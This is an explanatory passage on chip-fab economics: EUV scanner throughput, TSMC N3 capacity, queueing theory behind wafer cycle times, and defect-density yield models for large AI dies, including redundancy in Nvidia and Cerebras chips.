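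EUV exposures use relatively few photons, and random variation in where they land can break a line or close a hole. Fabs may choose a higher dose to make such errors rarer.

The layout of the fields probably matters less for AI chips. ASML's rated layout has 96 fields with a total area of about 82,000 square millimetres, more than the wafer's 71,000 because some fields hang over the edge. A fab that prints smaller fields needs more of them, so the scanner spends more time moving between them. But the largest AI dies nearly fill a field, so their layout should be close to the rated one.

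The collector mirror gathers light from the tin droplets and slowly gets dirty. Less light then reaches the wafer, and each exposure takes longer.

The next table estimates the combined effect of these conditions on the NXE:3800E and its predecessor, the NXE:3600D, which ASML rates at 160 wafers an hour. The estimates assume a dose of 60 millijoules and a mirror that reflects a tenth less light than it did when new. They also assume that each wafer spends 10 seconds on steps other than exposure in the older machine and 7 seconds in the newer one, which moves wafers faster. These assumptions are guesses, because fabs do not usually disclose their doses.

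| Wafers per hour | NXE:3600D | NXE:3800E |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's rating at 30 millijoules | 160 | 230 |
| At 60 millijoules | 103 | 148 |
| With a dirty mirror | 95 | 137 |
| Averaged over all hours, at 90% availability | 86 | 124 |
| With 15% of available time idle or used for tests | 73 | 105 |

Patel's average of 68 is close to the result for the older machine and well below the result for the newer one. He says he ignored improvements in newer scanners for simplicity. His figure is therefore plausible for a fab with many older scanners but probably too low for a new fab full of the current model.

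For the NXE:3600D, the gap between 160 and 73 wafers an hour is 87, and the higher dose accounts for 57 of those. A more sensitive resist or a brighter light source could recover those 57 wafers, but better management couldn't, because the longer exposure is part of making a working chip. The other 30 come from lost machine time, but some of that time goes to necessary maintenance and tests, and some of the idle time keeps queues short.

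This also makes a single OEE figure hard to interpret. The older scanner's OEE is 46% if the reference speed is ASML's rating, but 71% if it is the fastest the scanner can run at the dose the fab needs.

ASML's data show how much the output of real scanners varies. According to Maas and colleagues, EUV scanners had exposed 59 million wafers by the end of 2021 and 111 million a year later, while the total number of machines shipped rose from 127 to 181. That is about 940 wafers a day for each machine shipped. Working machines averaged more, because some of the 181 had only just arrived. If new machines take six months to enter service, the average for working machines is about 1,100, compared with Patel's planning figure of about 1,600.

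The best machine, an NXE:3600D, averaged more than 2,900 wafers a day for a week in 2022, or about 120 an hour. At the table's dose of 60 millijoules, that model could process only 103 an hour even if it never stopped, so the fab must have used a much lower dose.

Availability has improved since EUV entered volume production. ASML reported average uptime of about 75% in 2019, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TWINSCAN Machine Uptime*. Customers who put off upgrades got about 85%. On the NXE:3400C, replacing a faulty mirror took 8–10 hours instead of 48.

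### How N3 loading can exceed 100%

Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC's effective N3 utilisation to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026. Fab loading can exceed 100% because it is measured against nameplate capacity, a planned figure that a fab can beat. Tool utilisation cannot, because a machine can't process wafers for more hours than it is available.

N3's nameplate capacity is uncertain. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who put it at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. If TSMC started 168,000 wafers a month, its loading would be 105% on the lower figure and 96% on the higher one. A reported loading slightly above 100% is therefore good evidence that the fabs are full, but it does little to show that they are running above planned capacity.

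TSMC has several ways to start more N3 wafers without waiting for a new building. One is converting N5 tools to N3, which it is already doing. Global Semi Research expects N3 capacity in Taiwan to pass 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, partly because of this conversion. The converted tools push loading above 100% only until they are counted in the nameplate capacity.

TSMC's sales are consistent with such a shift. N3 revenue grew by about 28% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while N5 revenue fell by about 1%, estimated by applying each node's share of wafer revenue to total revenue. Higher N3 prices probably explain part of the difference.

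Another method is to start a wafer in an N3 fab and make some of its layers in a different fab. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC is doing this, and TSMC itself refers to "flexible capacity support among N7, N5, and N3 nodes." The method works because the nodes use some of the same machines. Global Semi Research gives the later stages of N5 and N3 production as an example, and says that TSMC has moved some of this work to Fab 15B.

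TSMC can also make its existing machines faster. When ASML reported results in April, its finance chief described upgrades to installed scanners as a very fast way for customers to add capacity. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reports that ASML's sales of services and upgrades rose by 26% in 2025 to €8.2 billion, partly because customers were using their scanners more heavily and upgrading more of them. Larger gains will take longer, since ASML plans a scanner rated at 260 wafers an hour for around 2028 and one rated at 330 by 2031. The faster one relies on raising the power of the light source from 600 to 1,000 watts, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

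Suppose N3 has a nameplate capacity of 170,000 wafers a month, and moving layers elsewhere saves 5% of the time each wafer needs on the bottleneck machines. The fabs can then start 170,000 / 0.95, or about 179,000 wafers a month. If upgrades also make the bottleneck machines 4.5% faster, the same gain as going from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, the total rises to about 187,000. Loading is then 110%.

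Improving the scanners raises the fab's output only until another group of machines becomes the bottleneck. In the invented fab above, the etching machines can handle 60,000 wafers a month, so increasing the scanners' capacity by more than 20% would not raise output beyond that.

Moving work to another fab also uses capacity there, so it increases TSMC's total output only if that fab has machines to spare. Global Semi Research reports that demand for 6 and 7 nm chips has risen too. Adding machines to the N3 fabs is difficult because, according to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC is short of cleanroom space. The next N3 fab in Taiwan is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027, according to 张.

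## Why wafers spend most of their time waiting

A fab that starts 50,000 wafers this month will finish them about three months later. A wafer's cycle time is the time from its entry into the fab to its exit. Its raw process time is how long it would take without waiting. The X-factor is cycle time divided by raw process time, which is 3 for the earlier example of a wafer that takes twelve weeks instead of four.

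The wafers inside the fab at any moment are its work in progress. Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, links them to cycle time:

work in progress = wafers finished per month × cycle time in months

The law holds even when the flow is irregular, as long as the fab finishes about as many wafers as it starts. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of three months holds 150,000 unfinished wafers, because everything it started in the last three months is still inside.

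A long cycle time does not reduce a fab's output. If the cycle time fell from three months to one, the fab would still finish 50,000 wafers a month, but it would hold 50,000 unfinished wafers instead of 150,000. Starting more wafers than the bottleneck can handle doesn't raise output either. Suppose the fab starts 51,000 wafers a month and finishes 50,000. After a year it holds 162,000 unfinished wafers, and a new wafer takes about a week longer to get through.

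### How much of the time is waiting

The best public evidence comes from a Bosch fab in Reutlingen, Germany, which makes sensors for cars and consumer electronics. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (Manafzadeh Dizbin, 2020) analyses the fab's 2018 records, which cover 16,305 lots and 500 machines. A lot is a group of wafers, usually 25, that travel together in one pod. The records show when each lot joined a queue, entered a machine and left it.

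Half of the lots spent more than 70% of their time in the fab waiting, an X-factor of 3.3 or more. The share ranged from about 40% to 90%, and most cycle times fell between 15 and 100 days. The true share of waiting is probably somewhat higher, because the processing times include machine setups and any breakdowns while a lot was in the machine.

This fab processes 200-millimetre wafers, an older and smaller size, so its results may not apply to leading-edge fabs. Chipmakers treat their cycle times as trade secrets, and the published figures for advanced processes are estimates.

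| Date of estimate | Process | Time in the fab |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 28 nm | about 40 days |
| 2017 | 14 and 10 nm | about 60 days |
| 2017 (forecast) | 7 nm | 80–85 days |
| 2021 | Advanced processes in general | 14–20 weeks |
| 2025 | 2 nm | about 120 days |

The 2017 figures come from Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. The 2021 range is from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group quoted by EmbeddedRelated, and the 2025 figure is from van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025). In early 2026, Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* reported that TSMC takes four to six months for fabrication and packaging together. Subtracting the trade group's maximum of six weeks for packaging and testing would leave roughly two and a half months or more for fabrication.

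Robert Leachman, who studies fab operations at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that fabs take 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer on average. At that rate, the 70 layers that Patel estimates at 3 nm would take 70 to 105 days, which is consistent with Patel's figure of about three months.

An X-factor of 3.3 would also be plausible at the leading edge. A 90-day cycle time would then include 27 days of processing, or about 39 minutes for each of 1,000 steps. In an example from Leachman, a lot spends 45 minutes at a scanner, though each wafer is exposed for only about a minute. No wafer can move on until the whole lot is finished, so each wafer also spends much of its "processing" time waiting.

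### One machine and its queue

Queues form even in front of machines that have enough capacity. Suppose lots arrive at a machine at random, and the time it needs for each one also varies at random. Let t be the average process time, u the tool utilisation, and L the average number of lots already at the machine when a new one arrives. The machine has to finish those L lots and then process the new one, so the average time T that a lot spends there is:

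T = (L + 1) × t

This treats a half-finished lot as if it still needed a full process time. That is correct on average for the exponential distribution, the standard model of random times. Lots arrive at a rate of u / t, so Little's law gives L = (u / t) × T. Putting this into the first equation gives T = uT + t, and therefore:

X-factor = T / t = 1 / (1 − u)

| Tool utilisation | X-factor | Average wait if a lot takes one hour to process |
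|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 hour |
| 75% | 4 | 3 hours |
| 85% | 6.7 | 5.7 hours |
| 90% | 10 | 9 hours |
| 95% | 20 | 19 hours |

Going from 90% to 95% raises the machine's output by less than 6% but doubles the time that each lot spends there.

The queue grows because a machine can't use its idle time to process wafers that haven't arrived yet. If a doctor's ten o'clock patient is late and three patients then turn up together, two of them have to wait, even though the doctor was free earlier. According to INFICON's *The Three Fundamental Drivers of Fab Cycle Time*, cycle times start to get long above about 85% utilisation, which is probably why many fabs plan to load most of their machines no higher than that.

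### Kingman's approximation

Real arrivals and process times may be more or less regular than this model assumes. An approximation named after the British mathematician John Kingman takes that into account:

waiting time ≈ [u / (1 − u)] × [(cₐ² + cₚ²) / 2] × t

The first term depends on how busy the machine is. The second measures variability using cₐ, the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap, and cₚ, the same ratio for process times. Both are 0 when arrivals and process times are perfectly regular, and 1 in the random model above. The last term, t, is the average process time, so wafers wait longer at slow steps than at fast ones with the same utilisation.

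Because the terms multiply, halving the variability term halves the wait at any utilisation. With no variability, a machine could be busy nearly all the time without a queue forming.

Manafzadeh Dizbin found that cₐ was between 0.8 and 1.8 for most of Bosch's machines and cₚ was mainly between 0.2 and 0.7. The table shows the X-factor at a single machine for the two ends of those ranges.

| Tool utilisation | Least variable | Random model | Most variable |
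|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 85% | 2.9 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| 95% | 7.5 | 20.0 | 36.4 |

Kingman's approximation predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. *A Study on the Impact of Lot Priorities on Cycle Times* (Wartelle, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues, 2023) used data on 20 machines in an STMicroelectronics fab in Crolles, France. Arrivals there were so uneven that the approximation would predict waits almost four times as long as in the random model. But in a simulation using the real arrivals, lots waited 110 minutes on average, compared with 99 in the random model.

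One likely reason is that the approximation treats the gaps between arrivals as independent. In a fab, a long gap often follows a burst of lots, giving the machine time to catch up. Dependence can also make queues longer. At Bosch, long process times tended to come in runs, perhaps because the fab processes similar lots one after another, and such runs lengthen queues much as higher variability does.

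### Sharing a queue between machines

Waits are much shorter if several interchangeable machines serve one queue. A lot then has to wait only if all of them are busy. If m is the number of machines and C the probability that all are busy when a lot arrives, the average wait in the random model is:

waiting time = C × t / [m × (1 − u)]

| Machines, each 90% utilised | Chance that all are busy | Average wait, in process times |
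|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 85% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 76% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.7 |

The chance of finding every machine busy falls slowly as the number of machines grows, but with ten machines, one soon becomes free. A breakdown or an unusually slow lot also holds up only one of the ten. In real fabs, INFICON has often seen the time per visit fall by about half when a second machine can do the same step, which is close to what the table implies.

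A large fab may have dozens of similar machines, so these numbers suggest that its queues should be short.

### Why fabs do worse than the formulas

Similar machines are often not interchangeable. Before a machine can run a particular step, engineers have to qualify it by checking that it produces the right result. They may limit a step to a few machines to protect yield, or because they have not had time to qualify more. A batch of wafers that can use only two of a fab's 200 etching machines may wait almost as long as it would in a fab that had just two.

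Wafers keep returning to the same machines, so a disturbance in one place spreads through the fab. Lots at Bosch went through 13 to 43 layers, most of them on the same equipment. When many lots leave the scanners in quick succession, they can reach the etching machines close together and later return to the scanners. The fab must also decide which layer to process first, and at Bosch, lots on one layer waited much longer for etching than lots on another.

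Lots wait both before and after a furnace because it processes several at once. Suppose a furnace holds six lots and one arrives every hour. The first waits five hours for the furnace to fill, and the average wait is two and a half hours. All six then come out together. If the next machine processes one lot at a time, the last lot waits for five others, and the average wait is two and a half times as long as that machine takes to process a lot. This happens even if that machine is idle for most of the day.

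One long stoppage delays wafers more than several short ones with the same total downtime. Suppose a machine can process one lot an hour and receives two every three hours. If it stops for 16 hours once a week, about 11 lots pile up, and the machine needs 32 hours after restarting to clear the backlog. If it instead stops eight times a week for two hours each, each backlog clears in four hours, and the average delay per lot falls from 2.3 hours to about 0.3. For this reason, INFICON advises fabs to split long maintenance jobs into shorter ones.

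Wafers cannot wait long before some steps. For example, a wafer may have to enter a furnace within a set time after cleaning, according to INFICON's *Managing Time Constraints between Process Steps in Wafer Fabs*, and a lot that misses this window has to go back to cleaning. The fab can hold lots before the cleaning step until the furnace has room, but then the cleaning machines may stand idle while lots wait. *Time Bound Control in a Stochastic Dynamic Wafer Fab* (Zhang, Pappert and Rose, 2016) describes this as a trade-off between losing capacity and losing yield.

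### Why owners accept the queues

Fab machines are so expensive that their owner wants to keep them busy, but in a fab with this much variability, busy machines create queues. Long cycle times are therefore partly a result of the owner's choice to run at high utilisation. Any fab could shorten them by starting far fewer wafers. An ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab running at very low utilisation could process wafers in close to their raw process time.

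Waiting wafers cost much less than idle machines. The $30 billion fab from the earlier examples holds 150,000 unfinished wafers. If they are half finished on average, they have cost about $7,000 each, or around $1 billion in total. At TSMC's discount rate of 9.5%, financing them costs $100 million a year, or about $170 for each wafer the fab makes. The fab's tools depreciate by more than $8,000 per wafer.

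Now suppose the fab's bottleneck is its 20 EUV scanners and the owner buys two more. They would cost at least $300 million, which adds $100 of depreciation to each wafer. With the same number of wafer starts, the scanners' utilisation falls from 90% to 82%, and the single-machine formula gives a wait of 4.5 process times per visit instead of 9. At Patel's 75 wafers an hour, a lot of 25 takes 20 minutes to process, so each visit becomes an hour and a half shorter. Over 20 visits, the lot saves 30 hours out of three months. This overstates the saving, because lots that can use several scanners would have waited less to begin with.

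The owner could also use the new scanners to start more wafers, but the queues would then return. If the other machines can keep up, 22 scanners at 90% utilisation can handle 55,000 wafers a month. At $30,000 a wafer, the additional 5,000 wafers bring in $135 million a month after $3,000 each in extra materials and energy, enough to pay for two $150 million scanners in less than three months. A fab with more orders than it can fill therefore has little reason to leave the new machines idle.

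A large cut in cycle time would require spare machines in every part of the fab. Adding 10% more machines to every group, in a fab with $25 billion of tools, would cost $2.5 billion, or $833 per wafer. If every group had been running at 85%, utilisation would fall to 77% and waits would fall by 40%. With 63 days of waiting in a 90-day cycle time, each wafer would come out at most 25 days sooner. The actual saving would be smaller because some waits, such as those for a furnace to fill, don't depend on utilisation in this way.

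Cutting those 25 days would save less than $50 per wafer in financing. Shorter cycle times also put fewer wafers at risk when a fault goes unnoticed and speed up learning about a new process. To make up the difference, customers would have to value the time saved at nearly $800 per wafer, or about 3% of the price. Some would probably pay that, but if the fab is sold out, it would earn even more by using the extra machines to process more wafers.

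### Paying to skip the queue

Fabs already sell shorter cycle times to some customers by moving certain lots, known as hot lots, to the front of each queue. This would make little difference if processing took up most of the cycle time.

Giving one lot priority shortens its wait but makes other lots wait longer. According to INFICON's *New Metric*, when a lot goes to the front of the queue, every lot already there waits longer by that lot's process time. The average wait across all lots stays the same if priority and ordinary lots have the same average process time and the machine finishes each lot before starting another. The next table applies Wartelle and colleagues' formulas to a single machine at 90% utilisation.

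| Share of lots with priority | Wait of priority lots, in process times | Wait of other lots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 14.1 | 9.0 |

The simulation of the machines in Crolles gave a similar result. When priority lots made up less than 10% of the total, they sped up by more than 300% and the others slowed by less than 10%. Keeping the slowdown of the other lots below 20% meant limiting priority lots to 27% of the total. The simulation covered one group of machines over two weeks, so a whole fab could behave differently.

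Prioritizing some lots can also make delivery dates less predictable. The simulations in *Trade-offs in cycle time management* showed that a larger share of priority lots sharply increased the average and the spread of the other lots' cycle times. Some fabs keep machines idle while waiting for their most urgent lots, which also reduces output.

Whether giving urgent lots priority is worth its cost depends on how busy the fab is. Neuner, Haeussler and colleagues (2022) simulated a small fab in *Putting a Price Tag on Hot Lots and Expediting in Semiconductor Manufacturing* and added up the costs of holding stock and delivering late. With the bottleneck at 90% utilisation, priority cut these costs by 4–5%. At 95%, it still helped when 20% of lots were urgent, but not when 40% were.

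Reported prices suggest that some customers value speed highly. In July 2024, DIGITIMES reported that Chinese customers were willing to pay TSMC 40% extra for its fastest service. Zuhair, in *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay*, cites a JPMorgan analyst who put the premium at up to 100%. On a $30,000 wafer, these premiums would add $12,000–30,000. These reports rely on unnamed sources and one analyst, and only the most impatient customers would pay so much. Culpium also reports large premiums, and says TSMC does not guarantee such orders a place. A fab can't sell priority to everyone, because priority lots move faster only if most other lots wait.

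### How much of the waiting is avoidable

Long cycle times may reflect poor management as well as choice. High utilisation lengthens queues only if there is variability, and some of that comes from poor management. Penttili (2005), in *Reducing Variability in a Semiconductor Manufacturing Environment*, studied an Intel flash memory fab in New Mexico whose lithography machines were heavily used. The main source of variability there was the uneven arrival of lots. The fab's performance targets contributed to the problem because they could reward operators for behaviour that made the flow less even. Penttili recommended changing which machines handled which steps, giving operators standard rules for choosing the next lot, and changing how the fab carried out maintenance, none of which requires a new scanner.

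More recent data also suggest that utilisation is not the whole explanation. INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* tests queueing theory on a year and a half of records from a fab. Variability in process times had the strongest link with cycle time, and utilisation mattered less than the theory predicts. But all the overall correlations were weak, at 0.13 or less in magnitude. The fab also seems to have sent extra staff to some machines when they became busy, which would hide part of the effect of utilisation. The theory also predicts a steep curve, which a simple correlation can understate because it measures how well a straight line fits the data.

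A fab that reduces variability may choose to keep its cycle time long and start more wafers instead. INFICON's *FabTime Newsletter* (2025) gives the example of a fab that aims for an X-factor of 3. With high variability, it can run its bottleneck at only 80.1% utilisation and still meet that target. With less variability it can reach 84%, and with less still, 87%. If the fab starts 50,000 wafers a month at 80.1%, moving to 84% would allow about 2,400 more each month. INFICON, which sells software for this purpose, concedes that the example may exaggerate the gain.

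The avoidable variability is therefore a real loss, but cycle time alone doesn't show how large it is. A well-run fab and a badly run one can both take three months to finish a wafer if the well-run fab uses its advantage to make more wafers.

Other kinds of variability are expensive to remove. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, plans to process every wafer individually instead of in batches. Ishimaru, of Rapidus, has presented a simulation from 2000 in which single-wafer processing cut cycle time by 40%, or by 60% with lots of 13 wafers instead of 25. According to van Gerven, the company promises cycle times of 50 days at 2 nm, compared with the typical 120, and 15 days for urgent lots. But single-wafer processing lowers the output of some machines and requires more expensive equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. Rapidus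 does not plan to start mass production until 2027, so these cycle times are still targets.

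## Yield: how many chips on a wafer work

Yield is the share of output that turns out good. Fabs use the word for three different shares.

Line yield is the share of started wafers that finish production. The rest break, or a machine processes them so badly that the fab scraps them. Die yield, also called functional yield, is the share of the finished wafers' dies that work. Parametric yield is the share of working dies that are fast enough and use little enough power to sell.

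Suppose a fab starts 100 wafers, each with room for 64 large AI dies. A line yield of 98% leaves 6,272 of the 6,400 possible dies, a die yield of 45% leaves 2,822, and a parametric yield of 95% leaves 2,681 that the fab can sell, or 42% of the original 6,400.

A company can have trouble with die yield and parametric yield at the same time. When Lip-Bu Tan took over Intel in early 2025, both were low and unpredictable at 18A, Intel's newest node, according to Tom's Hardware. Intel decided to stabilise the chips' performance first. By June 2026 it had largely done so and was working on yield, according to TrendForce's *Intel Says 18A May Reach Strong Margins by 2027* (2026).

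### Random and systematic defects

Random defects can land anywhere on a wafer. A speck of dust may fall across two wires, or too few photons may reach a spot where the scanner should have opened a hole. Systematic defects keep appearing in the same places, because the process prints a certain shape badly, for instance, or a film always comes out too thin near the wafer's edge. Engineers can often remove a systematic defect by finding its cause and changing the design or the machine settings. Random defects take longer to reduce because they have many small causes.

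Defect density, or D0, is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. At a D0 of 0.1, which is typical of a mature advanced process, a 300 mm wafer has about 71 such defects. If they came equally from 1,000 process steps, each step would cause about one defect per 14 wafers.

TSMC's N5 had fewer defects than N7 at the same stage. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, suggests this was partly because N5 made more use of EUV, which reduced the number of steps.

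### The Poisson model

The simplest yield model assumes that fatal defects fall at random and that a single one ruins a die. A die of area A then has A × D0 defects on average. Divide the die into n squares, each too small to hold more than one defect. The chance that a given square has a defect is A × D0 / n, and the die works only if all n squares are clean:

Y = (1 − A × D0 / n)^n

As the squares get smaller and n grows, this approaches:

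Y = exp(−A × D0)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The formula is called the Poisson model, after the probability distribution that describes random counts of this kind.

A phone processor might measure 100 mm² and an AI processor 800 mm², close to the largest die a scanner can print in one exposure. At a D0 of 0.1 defects per cm², the phone die has 0.1 defects on average and a yield of exp(−0.1), or 90%. The AI die has 0.8 defects on average and a yield of exp(−0.8), or 45%. The AI die's yield is lower because it covers the area of eight phone dies, all of which have to be free of defects. The chance of that is 0.905 to the eighth power, or 45%.

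The wafer is round and dies are rectangular, so some dies at the edge are incomplete. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer of radius r is:

dies per wafer ≈ πr² / A − 2πr / √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off. The table uses this formula and the reported starting price of $30,000 for an N2 wafer.

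| At 0.1 defects per cm² | Phone die | AI die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 100 mm² | 800 mm² |
| Whole dies per wafer | 640 | 64 |
| Yield | 90% | 45% |
| Good dies per wafer | 579 | 29 |
| Wafer price per good die | $52 | $1,030 |

The AI die is eight times as large as the phone die but costs 20 times as much. Even without defects, it would cost ten times as much rather than eight, because large dies fit a round wafer poorly. The 64 whole AI dies cover only 72% of the wafer, compared with 91% for the phone dies. Defects double the cost ratio from ten to 20.

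The die count is approximate because it also depends on the die's proportions and on how close to the wafer's edge the fab can print. For a die of 814 mm², the formula gives 63 dies per wafer. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) gives 72, which would cover 83% of the wafer instead of 73%.

Large dies are also much more sensitive to changes in defect density.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of phone die | Yield of AI die |
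|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |

A fab with a D0 of 0.5 defects per square centimetre would get about one perfect AI die from each wafer. Cutress describes any D0 below 0.5 as usually good, which may be true for small chips. Halving D0 from 0.1 to 0.05 gives 5% more good phone dies and 49% more good AI dies. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month would have to start nearly 75,000 to get the same increase in AI dies without lowering D0.

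The Poisson model covers only random defects. Engineers can add systematic ones with a factor Y₀, the yield that would remain if there were no random defects:

Y = Y₀ × exp(−A × D0)

Comparing two products made in the same way can separate the two causes. Suppose the phone die yields 81.4% and the AI die 40.4%. If Y₀ is the same for both, the ratio between these yields implies a D0 of 0.1, which makes Y₀ 90%. Systematic problems therefore ruin a tenth of the dies of either size. In practice Y₀ often differs between products because it depends on the design, so engineers also map where failures occur on each wafer.

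### Why clustered defects do less damage

Real defects tend to cluster. One region of a wafer may have many defects while another has almost none, and some wafers are worse than others. Clustering raises yield for a given average density, because a second defect on an already ruined die does no further harm.

At a D0 of 0.1, about 51 defects land on a wafer's 64 AI dies. If they land at random, they ruin 35 dies, 12 of which have two or more defects, and the wafer yields 45%. If the same number all land on one half of the wafer, that half has a D0 of 0.2 and yields 20%, while the clean half yields 100%. The wafer as a whole then yields 60%.

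Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, explain how engineers came to include clustering in their models. In 1964 Murphy noticed that the Poisson model was far too pessimistic for large chips. He let the defect density vary, with values near the average most likely and none above twice the average. If λ stands for A × D0, the average number of defects per die, Murphy's model gives:

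Y = [(1 − exp(−λ)) / λ]²

Later researchers described the variation with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve whose spread can be adjusted to fit a fab's data. The result is the negative binomial model:

Y = (1 + λ / α)^−α

The cluster parameter α is small when defects are strongly clustered. Bogdanov and colleagues give a typical range of 0.3 to 7 and say that clustering practically disappears when α is above 4 or 5. As α grows, the formula approaches the Poisson model.

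| Model, at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield of phone die | Yield of AI die |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 90.5% | 44.9% |
| Murphy | 90.6% | 47.4% |
| Negative binomial, α = 7 | 90.5% | 46.9% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 90.7% | 51.0% |
| Negative binomial, α = 0.3 | 91.7% | 67.7% |

The choice of model hardly matters for the phone die but can change the AI die's predicted yield by more than 20 percentage points. An engineer with data only from small dies therefore cannot predict the yield of a large one with much confidence.

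The negative binomial formula also assumes that defect clusters are larger than dies, which may be wrong for an AI processor. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a separate model for chips of around a square inch, or 645 mm², which may be larger than the clusters. Suppose data from small dies give an α of 2, but each AI die covers two regions whose defect densities vary independently. The die's yield is then 48% instead of the 51% the formula predicts, since both regions have to be free of defects.

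When engineers calculate defect density from yield, the result depends on the yield model they use. If half of a fab's 800 mm² dies work, D0 is 0.087 defects per cm² under the Poisson model, 0.092 under Murphy's, and 0.125 under the negative binomial with an α of 1. Two companies could therefore report different defect densities for the same wafers.

### Selling chips with defects

All of these models count a die as lost if it has a single fatal defect. But a large processor contains many copies of the same circuit, called cores, and a defect in one core need not affect the others. The manufacturer can switch off the defective core and sell the rest of the chip.

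Chipmakers have long done this. In 2006 Intel sold a two-core processor as the Core Duo. If one core was faulty, Intel disabled it and sold the chip as a Core Solo. Sorting chips into products according to how well they work is called binning. Manufacturers also bin by speed, so a die too slow for the most expensive version may still be good enough for a cheaper one.

Nvidia builds spare cores into its largest AI chips. The die of the H100, an accelerator released in 2022, measures 814 mm² and has 144 cores, according to Cerebras. Even the best version of the H100 uses only 132 of them, so Nvidia can still sell a die with up to 12 defective cores as that version.

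The number of dies this saves depends on how much of the chip has spares. Let f be the share of the die where any defect is still fatal. If the chip has enough spare cores to replace all the faulty ones:

usable share = exp(−f × A × D0)

Cerebras says that memory, controllers and internal connections may take up as much as half of such a chip. If none of these parts could tolerate a defect, f would be 50%. They can have spares too, so f is probably lower. The table applies this to the 800 mm² die, again at a D0 of 0.1.

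| Share of die where a defect is fatal | Usable share | Usable dies per wafer | Wafer price per usable die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 29 | $1,030 |
| 50% | 67% | 43 | $700 |
| 10% | 92% | 59 | $510 |

Nvidia's 12 spare cores are more than random defects alone would require. If the cores cover half of the 800 mm² die, they have 0.4 defects between them on average, and the chance of more than two is below 1%. Nvidia probably wants the other spares for clusters of defects and for cores that work but are too slow or use too much power. A large reserve also helps when a process is new and has more defects.

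Spare cores make each die larger but increase the number of usable dies per wafer. Without the 12 spares, the 800 mm² die would shrink to about 767 mm². A wafer would then hold 68 dies, of which 31 or 32 would be free of defects. With the spares, a wafer yields at least 43 usable dies, each with the same number of active cores.

Redundancy also reduces the benefit of a cleaner process. Halving D0 from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the number of perfect AI dies by 49%. If defects are fatal in only half of the die, the number of usable dies rises by 22%, from 43 to 52. If they are fatal in only a tenth of it, the number rises by 4%.

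Designers can also split a large processor into two dies. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², and 96 work at a D0 of 0.1, enough for 48 processors, compared with 29 when each processor is a single large die. The gain depends on testing the dies before joining them. If the manufacturer paired them at random, the chance that both worked would again be 45%. The two halves also need extra circuits to communicate, and packaging can ruin some pairs.

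### A chip the size of a wafer

The American company Cerebras takes redundancy to an extreme by making one chip from a whole wafer. Its WSE-3 is a square of 46,225 mm², more than 50 times the size of the largest die a scanner can print in one exposure. SemiAnalysis describes it as a grid of 84 identical sections. According to AIwire (2019), Cerebras worked with TSMC for more than two years on a way to run wires across the gaps between the sections, where a saw would normally cut.

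At a D0 of 0.1, the chip has 46 fatal defects on average. The Poisson model gives a chance of about 1 in 10²⁰ that a wafer has none, so Cerebras could never sell a chip that needed every part to work.

Cerebras's WSE-3 has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active. When a core is faulty, the chip uses spare connections to send data around it. Each core covers about 0.05 mm², compared with roughly 6 mm² for an H100 core, so a defect disables much less silicon. Cerebras calculates that defects would disable about 360 mm² across a wafer of H100-sized dies, but only 2.2 mm² on its own chip.

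This comparison overstates the practical advantage. Nvidia switches off 12 cores in every H100 it sells, whether or not they are faulty, and Cerebras also leaves far more cores idle than 46 defects would require. The WSE-3 has 93% of its cores active, and the H100 has 92%.

AIwire reported that Cerebras could use every wafer TSMC delivered for the first version of its chip, a "100 percent yield." A wafer counts as good in this figure if enough of its cores work, so every chip could still have dozens of defects. The figure also excludes any wafers that TSMC scrapped before delivery, so the line yield could have been below 100%.

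### What a quoted yield means

Tan said in November 2026 that yield at 18A had reached 70% (Shilov, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, 2026). He did not say whether he meant functional yield, parametric yield or the share of chips Intel could sell (凤凰网, *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期*, 2026). In the industry, "yield" usually means functional yield.

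Even if he did mean functional yield, the figure does not show how clean the process is unless the die size is known. Under the Poisson model, a 70% yield implies a D0 of 0.36 for a 100 mm² die and 0.045 for an 800 mm² die, which would be excellent. Intel uses 18A for parts of its laptop and server processors. The laptop dies are much smaller than an AI accelerator, so if the 70% refers to them, D0 is closer to 0.36. At that defect density, only about 6% of 800 mm² dies would be perfect. These estimates assume Intel counts only perfect dies. If it also counts dies with cores switched off, the real defect density is higher.

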